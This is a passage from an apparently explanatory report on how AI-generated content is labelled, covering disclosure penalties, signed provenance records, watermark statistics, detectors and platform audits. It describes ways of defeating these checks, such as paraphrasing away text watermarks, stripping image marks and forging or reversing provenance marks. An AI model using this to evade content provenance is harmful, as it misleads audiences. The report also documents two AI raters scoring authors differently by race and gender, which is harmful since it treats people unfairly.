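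However, the panel was always right, because the researchers set it by hand to show strong evidence for genuine texts and none for inventions. They tested the automatic version separately on 200 AI answers, and it scored 0.535 at picking out the false ones, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect. The number of supporting sources did not help by itself, because many web pages also support popular misconceptions. Software built on stronger models might do better, but the experiment shows only that people use correct evidence when they get it.

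The comparison with the banner is even weaker. The genuine texts without a signal were always about quantum computing, while those with a banner were about silk or matcha, so some of the difference may come from the topics. This may be why the banner appears to raise belief in genuine texts, contrary to the much larger studies of headlines and news posts.

Even a reliable panel would favor established facts. Zhang and colleagues note that breaking news, new scientific ideas and oral traditions that nobody has put online have few sources behind them. A true eyewitness account of a riot would get a low score in the first hour, when viewers most need to know whether to believe it. Readers might also skip the text and look only at the score.

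The panel works equally well for human and AI writing, so using it doesn't require knowing how a text was made or judging whether its author is deceiving anyone. It suits encyclopaedia entries, news articles and chatbot answers, which make claims that others have documented. It is less useful for a picture like the Eiffel Tower fake, because a viewer who wants to know whether a protest took place can check for other reports but also needs to know whether the picture came from a camera.

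## What labels do to enjoyment and to trust in the author

People don't expect a short story to be true, so labels on fiction, poems and paintings can do little to prevent false beliefs about events. The labels can still change how much people enjoy a work and what they think of its creator. In many experiments, people rated the same content lower when they thought AI made it, a difference researchers call the AI disclosure penalty.

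If labels lower enjoyment and trust because of something readers reasonably care about, a rule that requires disclosure based on how content was made gives them information they want, even when the content misleads nobody. If the cause is prejudice against machines, the same rule makes honest authors lose some of their audience's goodwill and does little for readers.

### Originals and exact copies

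People cared where art came from long before AI could make it. *Art and authenticity* (2012), by the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom, reports five experiments on why people value an original above an identical duplicate. Jarrett (2012), in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*, describes one in which 180 people estimated the value of two unfamiliar paintings of the same covered bridge. Half read that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence, and they gave the paintings similar values. The other half read that one artist had copied the other, and they valued the copy especially low and the first painting especially high. Both groups knew that only one of each painting existed, so scarcity can't explain the gap.

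Newman and Bloom concluded that people value the creative act behind a picture as well as the picture itself, and found that physical contact with the artist also matters. In another experiment, 256 people read about either a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. They valued the sculpture much more when the sculptor had worked by hand than when machinery had done most of the work, but this made far less difference for the furniture.

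The participants judged imaginary cases and spent no money, but the results suggest that the AI disclosure penalty comes partly from an attitude older than AI. Someone who types a prompt has performed less of a creative act than someone who paints, whatever the picture looks like. Physical contact is less relevant, since no author touches a digital file.

*The Mind in the Object* gives a rival explanation, that people value some objects because they express a human mind. The researchers varied whether an object's symbolic content came from a person or from software. Human expression added value to symbolic objects, but not to objects that people valued for their function or looks. Neither touch nor creative performance could explain the result. If this is right, learning that software drew the water-cycle diagram shouldn't lower pupils' opinion of it, but learning that software wrote a poem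 might well lower their opinion of the poem.

### The same text with a different author

The largest study of the penalty, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026), reports 16 preregistered experiments on creative writing, run with 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024. In a typical experiment, everyone read a poem or short piece of fiction that ChatGPT had written. The researchers told some readers that the author was an AI model and others that it was a poet or a participant in an earlier study. Because the texts were identical, any difference in ratings came from what readers believed about the author.

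Readers who thought AI had written the text rated it 6.2% lower on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers then spent most of the project trying to eliminate this penalty.

The researchers first varied the writing, using first-person and third-person narrators, poetry and prose, and happy, sad and neutral subjects. Some stories had human characters, while others had animals, aliens or robots. In one experiment the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens, but not when they repeated the test with new stories.

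Next, they asked some readers to judge a text as art and others to judge its objective quality and coherence. The penalty was about the same in both groups. It also persisted when people first read an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities. Giving the AI a name and a gender didn't reduce the penalty either. This increased it in one experiment, but not in two repeat experiments with similar descriptions.

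The researchers had more reason to expect that human involvement would help, but readers told that a person had written the text using AI as a tool marked it down about as much as readers who thought AI had written it alone. In the last experiment, 1,572 people read prize-winning stories by human authors from a writing competition. Calling a story AI-written lowered its appeal by 0.393 points, and calling it the work of a person using AI lowered it by 0.390. The labels lowered the appeal of even well-written stories, and a human author's story wrongly labeled as AI-written would have lost as much appeal as one AI actually wrote.

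The researchers also asked readers how authentic, emotional or effortful a text seemed, and tested whether those answers could explain the lower ratings. Perceived authenticity could explain them in every experiment that measured it. Once the researchers adjusted for it, the supposed use of AI no longer made a significant difference. Readers' feeling that AI threatened human identity, measured in two experiments, did not explain the lower ratings.

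This is weaker evidence about causes than it may seem, because readers rated authenticity after learning who had supposedly written the text. Calling it inauthentic may be little more than another way of saying that AI wrote it. In some experiments, readers' other answers also explained the penalty, including how much effort they thought the author had made and whether the author seemed to understand human feelings. In the *Online Appendix*, the researchers say they emphasise authenticity because it was the most consistent explanation and has intuitive appeal.

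### How firm the penalty for writing is

Some of the 16 experiments had much weaker results than the average. In one with 2,755 people, the AI label lowered enjoyment but had no significant effect on ratings of creativity or quality. In another, which used poems, one standard statistical method showed a penalty, but the regression that the researchers used to combine their experiments did not. The first method averages the effect over all the poems, while the regression estimates it for one baseline kind of poem, so the disagreement is probably less serious than it seems.

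The evidence that people say they enjoy AI writing less is much stronger than the evidence that they would pay less for it. In one experiment, readers could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another text, and those who thought AI had written the first text were about as willing to do so as the others. They didn't rate the text significantly lower either, unless the researchers had given the AI human traits. The experiment had only 864 people in four groups, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

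The project began with *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, March 2023), in which 1,383 people in the United States rated factual and fictional stories that ChatGPT had written about the moon landing, the disappearance of Amelia Earhart and the *Mona Lisa*. They gave similar ratings whether they thought ChatGPT or a human had written the stories. People did rate poems lower when they thought AI had written them, mainly poems in the first person, and the researchers suspected that people object only when a machine imitates human experience. The researchers' later experiments didn't support this, because people also rated prose lower when they thought AI had written it, and the narrator's perspective had no consistent effect.

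The researchers later left an early pilot out of their combined analysis because it included non-fiction, and this seems to have been the experiment with factual and fictional stories. Including the pilot gives similar overall results. The null result might mean that people mind AI less in factual stories than in poems about feelings, or that attitudes became more negative during 2023 as ChatGPT stopped being a novelty.

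All the participants came from an online panel, and the supposed human author was usually an anonymous participant in an earlier study. The experiments therefore show little about how fans would feel if a favourite novelist turned out to have used AI. The loss in that case could be much greater than 6.2%.

### Pictures and faces

Visual art shows a similar penalty, and one early study suggests that it affects judgements of profundity and monetary worth more than liking or beauty. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) showed 149 people 30 AI-made paintings, each randomly labelled "human-created" or "AI-created". People rated the paintings with a human label higher by 0.17 SD for liking, 0.22 SD for beauty, 0.47 SD for profundity and 0.61 SD for monetary worth.

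The AI label thus lowered people's ratings of a picture's meaning and price more than their ratings of its looks. This is roughly what one would expect if people, like many philosophers, treat artistic value as broader than beauty. But each person saw both labels many times, so they may have guessed what the researchers were studying. Bellaiche and colleagues also note that earlier experiments had mixed results, and several found little or no difference between supposedly human and supposedly AI art.

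Image generators have improved greatly since then. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, made new paintings with a recent Google model, Gemini 3 Pro Image, and kept 94 that people couldn't reliably identify as AI-made. In three experiments, people still preferred the paintings they thought a human had made, so visible flaws in AI images can't fully explain this preference.

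The gap was markedly smaller when people had to remember a four-digit number while they looked at the pictures, which left them less attention for thinking and encouraged quick, automatic reactions. The gap also shrank when each picture came with a text of about 30 words that helped viewers interpret it. The text worked mainly by making the pictures more interesting, not more immediately pleasing. This fits older research on human art. The review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* reports that background information increases non-experts' understanding and interest more than their pleasure.

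Articles about what AI can do did not change the penalty for AI-labelled creative writing, but texts about the work itself reduced it for pictures. Museums and galleries could use such texts, though a curator's note may help viewers notice something that is really in the picture or may suggest an intention that nobody had.

One study gives some indirect support to the idea that labels affect considered judgement more than first impressions. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people as they looked at 240 faces, half of them photographs and half AI-generated. Faces had a "Made with AI" label, a "Made by a human" label, or no label, and some of the labels were wrong.

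The measured brain responses didn't differ between real and AI faces, but they varied somewhat with the labels. Faces with any label tended to produce a larger early response. Faces with the wrong label tended to produce a larger later response, which researchers associate with re-evaluating what one sees. The signal usually linked to emotional engagement didn't change. People looked at labelled faces more often, but each look was shorter.

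The uncertainty ranges for both brain effects included zero, so those effects are tentative. The researchers also chose AI faces from a set that other people found clearly artificial, which may be how viewers sensed that some labels were wrong. They didn't ask whether people liked or trusted the faces, so the study can't show what causes the penalty. But they found no sign that a label dulls an immediate emotional response, which is consistent with the smaller penalty Wang and colleagues found in quick viewing.

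### Trust in people who admit using AI

Disclosing AI use can also reduce trust in the person or organisation that used it. *The transparency dilemma*, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, reports 13 experiments on trust in people such as professors, job applicants, analysts and artists, and in organisations such as investment funds. In each experiment, people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who didn't. More than 5,000 people took part, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less when the designer disclosed it.

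Trust fell even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the result. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The drop was smaller among people with favourable views of technology. In a preregistered study of 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins likewise found a penalty for messages that AI had only helped to write, as well as for those it had written entirely.

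Schilke and Reimann attribute their results to legitimacy, the sense that someone has acted in a proper and accepted way. Their follow-up paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, divides this into how typical the work seems for that kind of job, how committed the person seems, and how authentic the result seems. If people object partly because using AI seems abnormal, the loss of trust should shrink as AI use becomes normal. Concerns about commitment could last longer, because a student may still want a professor who reads the essays.

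People lost more trust in someone when a third party exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. Disclosure therefore harms a person's reputation less than exposure by someone else, but more than successfully keeping the secret.

### Longer notices and readers' trust

Most trials of news labels use a short statement that AI wrote an article, yet many readers say they want to know more. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) compared a short notice with a detailed one. All participants first read four articles without a notice. In two later sessions, half read articles with a one-line notice, and the rest read articles with a paragraph that listed what AI had done, confirmed that a human had checked the result and gave an address for reporting errors. The researchers analysed answers from 34 people.

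| | No notice | One-line notice | Detailed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles only (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Articles whose source readers chose to check | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Sessions after which readers would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The one-line notice had little effect on trust. The detailed notice lowered trust in lifestyle articles but not in political ones. Readers who saw the detailed notice also seemed less willing to subscribe, a difference that was just short of statistical significance overall but significant for articles written mostly by AI.

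About two-thirds of the participants nevertheless preferred the detailed version. They found it more open and liked knowing that a human had approved the article. Readers may therefore choose the notice that makes them trust the publisher less. This isn't necessarily irrational, because the notice can help them decide whether to subscribe. One participant saw no need to subscribe to an outlet that makes most of its articles with AI, since people could use AI to get the news themselves.

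The study is too small to settle how long notices should be. Everyone read the articles without notices first, so boredom or familiarity with the task could have affected the later results. The researchers also excluded six people who missed a notice in at least one session, although many readers of a real news site would miss notices too. The extra source-checking isn't clearly a sign of distrust, since participants mostly said they checked because a topic interested them.

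### Does everyone pay the same penalty?

A disclosure rule would be less fair if the same disclosure hurt some authors more than others. Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Penalizing Transparency?* with a single human-written news article about health. They varied the author's apparent race and gender and whether a notice said that AI tools had assisted. The 1,970 human raters scored the article lower when they saw the AI notice, but by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and the penalty didn't differ significantly by the author's race or gender.

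Two AI models rated the same article, and their ratings did differ by the author's race or gender. Without a notice disclosing AI assistance, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave higher ratings to Black authors than to Asian authors, and Qwen2.5, a small model, gave higher ratings to women than to men. These advantages largely disappeared with the notice. Black authors in the first case and women in the second therefore lost more by disclosing, but only because the models had rated them higher without the notice.

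These results are only partly reassuring about human readers. Each of the 18 versions of the page had about 110 raters, too few to detect a modest difference between groups. Only 53% of participants correctly remembered the author's race and gender and whether there was an AI notice. The test also used only one article, and results might differ for a cover letter or a poem. The results for AI raters matter too, because schools and employers increasingly use software to assess writing. But both models tested are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

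### Preference or bias?

The penalty may reflect a real preference. People may want a story from someone who has lived, or a painting from someone who had to learn to paint, and think less of a work without that human experience behind it. If so, a label helps them act on what they value. The penalty may instead be a bias, in which the label makes people misjudge qualities that don't depend on origin, such as whether the prose is clear.

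Newman and Bloom found a similar concern with origin in experiments that didn't involve AI, which favours the first reading. The pattern in Bellaiche and colleagues' results favours it too, since someone who cares about human expression has more reason to revise a judgement about depth than one about beauty. Some people also object to AI art because of lost jobs or because developers trained generators on artists' work without consent. Wang and colleagues describe the penalty as a bias, but accept that these objections are value judgements and not mistakes.

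But people also rated the quality of identical prose lower when it was labeled as AI-written. In Raj and colleagues' experiments, asking readers to judge objective quality and coherence didn't reduce this penalty, even though a story's coherence doesn't depend on who wrote it. This looks more like bias, although the readers then rated the story's general appeal, so other concerns may have affected their answers.

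Tests without labels also seem to support the charge of bias. *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2025) found that people shown unlabelled pairs of artworks, one human and one AI-made, tended to prefer the AI one. In *Eyes can tell*, by contrast, people who saw no labels seemed to prefer paintings they assumed humans had made. But blind tests show only which picture people would choose on looks alone, and people can reasonably care how something was made as well, as Kysar argues about other goods.

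The strongest evidence of bias is how little the penalty depends on what AI did. If readers mainly valued human creativity, they should mind less when a person wrote the story with some help from AI, and hardly at all when AI only corrected the spelling. Yet Raj and colleagues found the same penalty for stories written with AI as for stories written by AI alone, and Schilke and Reimann found that even using AI to proofread made people less trusted. Readers may, however, suspect that people who admit to a little AI use actually used a lot. That would be a guess about honesty rather than bias, and it might often be right.

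Better experiments could help show whether readers' different scores reflect a bias or a preference. Researchers could ask questions with checkable answers, such as whether a story contradicts itself. If readers report more contradictions in the same text when they think AI wrote it, they are misjudging it. Researchers could also show people that they had scored identical texts differently and let them revise their answers. Those who kept the gap because they cared who wrote the story would be expressing a preference, while those who closed it out of embarrassment would be correcting a bias.

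Another experiment could test why readers object to AI text by telling some that the AI's developers had paid the writers whose work they used, and showing others proof of how much of the text a person wrote. If this information reduced the penalty for an AI label, the penalty would reflect those concerns. If it didn't, the penalty might come from either a deep preference for human authorship or a reflex, so researchers would still need to ask people whether they stood by their scores after thinking it over. Researchers could also offer choices with real money, because people who care about human authorship should sometimes pay for it.

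Waiting to see if the penalty fades would be less informative. Prejudice against a new technology often weakens with familiarity, but sincere preferences change too. For now, the evidence best fits a mixture of prejudice and sincere preference. People seem to care about human authorship, especially when they judge meaning and worth, but the label also lowers ratings of things that authorship can't affect.

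Readers can also use a label as a hint about quality before they buy. Someone who has bought a poor AI-written gardening book may reasonably avoid the next one. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analysed 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers and found that some reviewers used "AI-generated" as shorthand for shallow, formulaic writing. Readers in Raj and colleagues' experiments had much less need for such a hint because they rated the text after reading it.

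### What the penalty does to honest disclosure

Whatever its cause, the penalty gives authors a reason to keep quiet about using AI. Suppose that disclosing AI use lowers trust in a designer by 20 points and that exposure by someone else lowers it by 30. A designer who stays silent has an expected loss of 30 points multiplied by the chance of exposure, which is less than 20 if that chance is below two-thirds. The loss from exposure may be larger than this, but most people who use AI to polish a text can probably expect never to be caught. Copyright law gives people whose works are largely AI-made a further reason to conceal it.

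In the market for self-published fiction, authors who disclose AI use seem to invite a penalty that their competitors avoid. Dibia cites a study that ran detection software on 14,419 genre-fiction titles and matched them to Amazon sales records. Books with substantial detected AI text were selling well and displacing books with none from the top of the rankings, and none of these AI-assisted books disclosed AI use.

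Omitting a label doesn't completely protect authors from suspicion of using AI. Dibia found complaints about AI authorship of unlabelled books in all eight categories, including gardening and American history. The complaints appeared in 35% of the critical reviews of books about generative AI, though that was only 13 of 37 reviews. In every other category, they appeared in no more than 6%. The most-suspected book still had an average of 4.1 stars. Unproven suspicion therefore seems to do a bestseller fairly little harm, but readers can also suspect a human author who writes in a formulaic way.

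In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann describe a choice between a backlash for disclosing AI use and the risk of exposure later. A legal duty to disclose adds a possible fine for those who are caught hiding it. If most authors obey, honest authors also no longer stand out for admitting something that their competitors hide, but if few obey, the law mainly disadvantages those who do.

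The EU avoids part of this problem for text by letting publishers omit the label when a person has checked the article and someone takes responsibility for it. Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that this exemption helps publishers, because a notice saying that a human had reviewed the work would still have reduced trust in them.

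## How reliably origin and deception can be established

The disclosure penalty gives people a reason to hide AI use, so a disclosure rule based on origin needs a way to find out how they made their content without relying on their word. A rule against deceptive content needs evidence about whether the content misleads people, and must have it before most of the audience sees the content.

### Signed records

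When a camera or image generator that supports the C2PA standard creates a picture, it writes a record of details such as the time, the tool and whether AI was involved. It also computes a hash, a short code derived from the exact contents of the file, and signs the record with a secret key. Other software can later check the signature against a list of trusted signers and compute the hash again. If even one pixel has changed, the two hashes differ.

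A successful check shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since but, as C2PA explains, it doesn't show that the content is true. A news site could sign the Lahore photograph, and the check would succeed whatever caption the site printed underneath.

The most common failure is a missing record. A screenshot creates a new file without one, and platforms often delete records from the files that users upload. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. When they downloaded their own test posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could still read. Records can also have gaps. If someone crops a photograph in a program that doesn't support C2PA and then opens it in one that does, the crop won't appear in the history, although whoever signs the new version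 implicitly vouches for the crop.

A record can also be false from the start. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) distinguish signing on a company's servers from signing on a device. An AI company can sign pictures on its own well-protected servers, but a determined camera owner may be able to make the camera sign something untrue. Young and colleagues think records from an ordinary offline camera can't give high confidence unless the maker builds in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of the hardware. Since version 2.3, the standard has graded signing certificates by security level, so software can treat strong and weak records differently.

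### Watermarks and the test behind them

Because a watermark is part of the content, it can survive a screenshot that loses the signed record. Detecting a watermark is a statistical test, which is easiest to explain for text. In a common design, a secret key determines how the vocabulary is split into two equal halves, usually called green and red, and the split changes from word to word. The language model picks green words a little more often than it otherwise would. People write without the key, so about half of their words are green by chance.

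*LR-DWM* (2026), a paper on one such watermark, explains that the detector calculates how unlikely a text's pattern of green words would be if a person had written it. In a simple version, a person writing 400 words would use about 200 green ones, with a standard deviation of 10. A text with 240 green words is four standard deviations above that, so its score is 4. About one in 30,000 human-written texts would score that high by chance.

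Whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold score for flagging a text, and so how many false alarms to accept. According to *ByteMark* (2026), 2.28% of human texts should score above 2, 0.135% above 3 and 0.003% above 4. A platform that checked a million human texts would wrongly flag about 1,350 with a threshold of 3 and about 30 with a threshold of 4.

These rates assume that every word is an independent draw, but people repeat themselves. When the detector in *ByteMark* counted every repetition, 5.1% of Chinese human texts and 4.0% of German ones scored above 2, roughly twice the expected rate. Counting each repeated combination only once avoided the problem. Developers can also set the threshold from human writing. *LR-DWM* scored 10,000 human texts and set the threshold at the level that 1% of them exceeded.

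False alarms are therefore fairly easy to control, but missed watermarks are harder to prevent. Suppose a model uses green words 60% of the time. Because the score grows with the square root of the text's length, it is 4 for 400 words, 2 for 100 words and only 1 for 25 words. If someone rewrites half the words in the 400-word text, the green share drops to about 55% and the score to 2. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) proposes tracking local patterns because paraphrasing defeats the overall score.

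A watermark's strength also depends on the content of the text. *TextSeal* (2026) shows mathematically that the signal is weak where the model is nearly certain of the next word. A sentence giving the date of an election can hardly carry a watermark, since there is only one right date, while a rambling essay can carry a strong one. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that its SynthID text watermark works best on long, varied answers and can survive light edits and mild paraphrasing.

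Image and audio watermarks are sturdier, but Young and colleagues cite researchers who removed them almost completely with little loss of quality. Young and colleagues expect skilled attackers to keep succeeding. California's AI Transparency Act requires marks to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as the technology allows, and they consider both technically infeasible.

A detected watermark is strong evidence that a particular company's system produced or processed the content, but a failed check is much weaker evidence that a person made it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes how the company added SynthID watermarks to images in May, to audio in July and, in the EU, to text in October. OpenAI's public checking tool covers only the company's own products and gives no verdict when it finds no signal.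 In that case, the content may have come from another company's generator, or somebody may have removed the watermark.

Watermarks are nevertheless common enough to be useful. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* reports that more than 20 billion items have been marked with SynthID since 2023. But companies have had commercial reasons to hold back. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Watermarking* that OpenAI reportedly chose in 2024 not to watermark ChatGPT's text, partly because people might then use ChatGPT less. They expect that widespread marking may need legal pressure, which the EU now applies.

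Signed records and watermarks work better together. A watermark can contain a reference number that leads to a stored copy of the signed record, so a checker can recover the file's full history even after someone has stripped the record from it. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show only results based on a valid signed record, whether attached to the file or recovered through a watermark, and leave weaker signals to forensic investigators.

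### Detectors and declarations

Investigators may check unmarked content with a detector, software that uses style or fine detail to estimate whether AI made it. Developers train detectors on examples of human and AI work. A high score shows that an item resembles the AI examples, but a reader can't check the reasons for the score as anyone can check a signature. *Unspectacular Feed* cites research showing that new generators remain a challenge for detectors, and that compression and resizing by social media platforms can reduce their accuracy.

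Recent tests have exposed weaknesses in AI detectors. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, reported in June 2026 that the text detector Pangram often misclassifies AI writing in rhyme. In August it found detectors for six of the thirteen companies it examined and "fooled all but one". McLennan, the editor of an arts news site, complains in the 2026 essay *It's Getting Expensive to Prove You're a Human Artist* that detectors also flag human work often enough for students and professionals to face false accusations.

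Unaided people do no better. A meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, which *Unspectacular Feed* cites, found that people's ability to spot deepfakes was not significantly above chance, though some kinds of training and assistance helped. Even specialists can be unsure. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 500 posts by hand and couldn't decide about 14 of them. Five posts in which they saw no clear sign of AI had a platform's AI label, so either they missed something or the platform made a mistake.

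YouTube handles this uncertainty sensibly. Creators can remove labels added by its own detection system, introduced in May 2026, but not labels based on more reliable signals.

Self-declaration needs no technology, can cover any AI tool, and can explain why someone used it, but it shows only what the uploader chose to say. On Instagram and TikTok, where Rijsbosch and colleagues could identify the source of a label, creators had added about 40% of the AI labels. But among the deepfakes they found by searching for terms such as "war" and "flood", only one had a caption that mentioned AI.

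Honest people also leave AI use undisclosed. One magazine creator interviewed for *Unspectacular Feed* used AI to extend images to fit a layout and didn't disclose it, partly because they worried that viewers would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. A participant in one of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups tried Instagram's disclosure option and couldn't tell what difference it made.

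### How much AI content platforms label

Several audits have tested all of this at once by uploading AI content and checking whether platforms labelled it. Indicator published 516 such posts on five platforms for its October 2025 audit, and the platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten generators and checked each post after 24 hours.

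| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's test, March 2026 | Labelled in Rijsbosch and colleagues' test, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |

The platforms tested in September labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. The apparent improvement over the earlier test is uncertain because the two tests used different generators and the later one was small. Performance can also decline. In March, according to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models. In September, YouTube missed an OpenAI video that had both a signed record and a watermark.

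These were easy cases, because the researchers had not tried to hide anything and 15 of the 17 files had a machine-readable mark. Most of the misses therefore happened because platforms didn't read or act on existing marks. Platforms did worse on real posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues found 43 deepfakes among 400 posts on subjects such as elections and war, and only 14 (33%) had a platform label. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The sample is too small to give a rate for any whole platform, and Rijsbosch and colleagues may also have missed the most convincing fakes.

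### What readers can infer from a missing label

Suppose AI made 200 of the 1,000 items in a feed, and a labeling system correctly labels 60% of those and wrongly labels 1% of the rest.

| | Labelled | Not labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not AI-made | 8 | 792 | 800 |
| Total | 128 | 872 | 1,000 |

A label in this feed is good evidence of AI, since 120 of the 128 labelled items (94%) are AI-made. But 80 of the 872 unlabelled items (9.2%) are AI-made too. Before checking for a label, a reader would put the chance that an item is AI-made at 20%, so a missing label should roughly halve that estimate. If only a third of AI items were labelled, as with the deepfakes in the audit, about 14.5% of unlabelled items would be AI-made, and a missing label would be very weak evidence that an item was not AI-made.

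The implied authenticity effect is the extra credibility that unlabelled content gains when other content has labels. Some of that gain is reasonable, as these figures show, but readers are mistaken when they take "no label" to mean "no AI", or even "true".

That further step is riskier, because people who want to deceive will try hardest to avoid labels. In the earlier invented feed, 20 of the 200 AI items and 40 of the other 800 were misleading. If labels appear on only 7 of those 20 misleading AI items but on 113 of the 180 harmless ones, then 5.8% of labelled items mislead, compared with 6.0% of unlabelled items. A reader who took the label as a warning would be slightly worse informed than one who ignored it.

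### Experiments with missing and wrong labels

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested the effect in April 2025 on 877 Instagram users in Germany (*Implied Authenticity Effect?*). Everyone saw 12 posts, mostly about politics, six with real news photographs and six with AI images. One group saw no labels. In the other groups, three of the AI images were labeled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants said whether the event in each picture had happened.

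Labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.27 SD, and the two wordings worked equally well. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.057 SD, about a fifth as much. Most of that increase seems to have been for the real photographs, which is a benefit. The increase for unlabelled AI images was smaller and could have been due to chance, though the experiment was too small to distinguish the two increases reliably.

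An effect of 0.057 SD is tiny for any one picture, but it applies to everything without a label. If the German averages applied to the feed with 7 labeled and 53 unlabeled misleading items, labeling would reduce total belief in the 7 by less than it would raise total belief in the 53. The averages may not apply, since none of the real photographs in the experiment had a false caption.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey included photographs with false captions, and labels on other images made those captions more credible. The labels raised the share of people who recognised a false claim beside an AI image only from 82.1% to 84.9%, and made participants slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones.

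One group in that survey saw a faulty labelling system, in which a third of the posts were either AI images without labels or human-made images with them. This group believed false claims that came with AI images more often than people who saw correct labels. The wrong labels on human-made images made no significant difference to how well people judged those posts.

Of the 897 participants in the two groups that saw labels, 426 thought that missing an AI image and wrongly labelling a human one were equally bad, 301 thought missing an AI image was worse, 156 thought wrongly labelling a human one was worse, and 14 saw no problem. Most participants expected even occasional errors to make users lose trust in the system, and one person in a focus group said a single error would destroy that trust. By that standard, no current system could keep its users' trust, though people often say they would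 stop using something and then keep using it.

### Dismissing real content as fake

Fisher hoped that labels would stop people from dismissing genuine recordings as AI. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that liars gain from general doubt. A politician caught on camera only needs to make enough people unsure about the video, not prove that it is fake. Indicator lists the dismissal of real images as synthetic among the problems that labelling faces.

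Detection technology gives the accused politician's critics little help. They can show that a video has no known watermark, but many fakes have none either. An honest bystander's phone footage and an unmarked deepfake both fall among the 872 unlabelled items, so anyone determined to doubt the footage can truthfully say that some of those items are AI-made.

Someone can also add a false mark to a real picture. Young and colleagues call this kind of attack a "reversal" because it makes authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. They propose showing viewers which part of a picture someone has changed, so that a trivial AI edit doesn't discredit the rest. Some participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study worried that wrong labels on historical photographs could lead people to question events such as the Holocaust.

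People can wrongly dismiss real footage even when no one has lied about it. *Unspectacular Feed* describes how dramatic AI images of war may raise expectations of what destruction looks like, so that viewers find real footage unimpressive by comparison and reject it because it "looks like AI".

### Certifying what is real

If nobody can mark every fake, people could instead prove that genuine content is genuine. Young and colleagues expect attention to shift toward this approach as synthetic media become more common, and call for "certifying reality itself". A news photographer's camera would digitally sign each picture when taking it, editing software would record each change, and readers could check the signature and the edits.

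A few products have begun to adopt such records, including, according to Young and colleagues, the Google Pixel 10 phone and the Leica M11-P, Nikon Z6 III and Canon EOS R1 cameras. California will require camera and phone makers to offer them from 2028. YouTube can already show "Captured with a camera" when a record confirms it. But viewers can't use the record if a platform strips it from the file, as the audit found platforms commonly do with AI records.

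The invented feed shows why partial take-up of certificates is awkward. If 10% of the 800 human-made items are certified, 21.7% of the 920 uncertified items are AI-made. That is barely above the 20% in the whole feed, so a missing certificate is almost no evidence of AI origin. If 90% are certified, 71% of the uncertified items are AI-made. A missing certificate would then be informative, but it would cast suspicion on the 80 human-made items whose makers couldn't or didn't certify them.

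C2PA says it doesn't want to create a two-tier system. It answers the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials with "Maybe", then says they should assume nothing from the absence alone. That advice is right while few people use the system, but it will become harder to follow as more do. Records of origin can also endanger the person who made the content. C2PA gives the example of a human rights group that removes information about the person who filmed police violence before publishing the footage.

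A camera's signature can establish that a device recorded something at a certain time, but the scene may have been staged or the caption may be false.

Unlike a photo, a story has no camera to record its origin, so certifying that a person wrote it depends on other evidence. McLennan reports that after critics alleged that AI had written some of the winning entries for the 2026 Commonwealth short story prize, the Commonwealth Foundation asked the writers for drafts, outlines and manuscripts, spent a month examining them and cleared everyone. The magazine Granta, the prize's publishing partner, ended the partnership anyway, "for the sake of our own editorial integrity".

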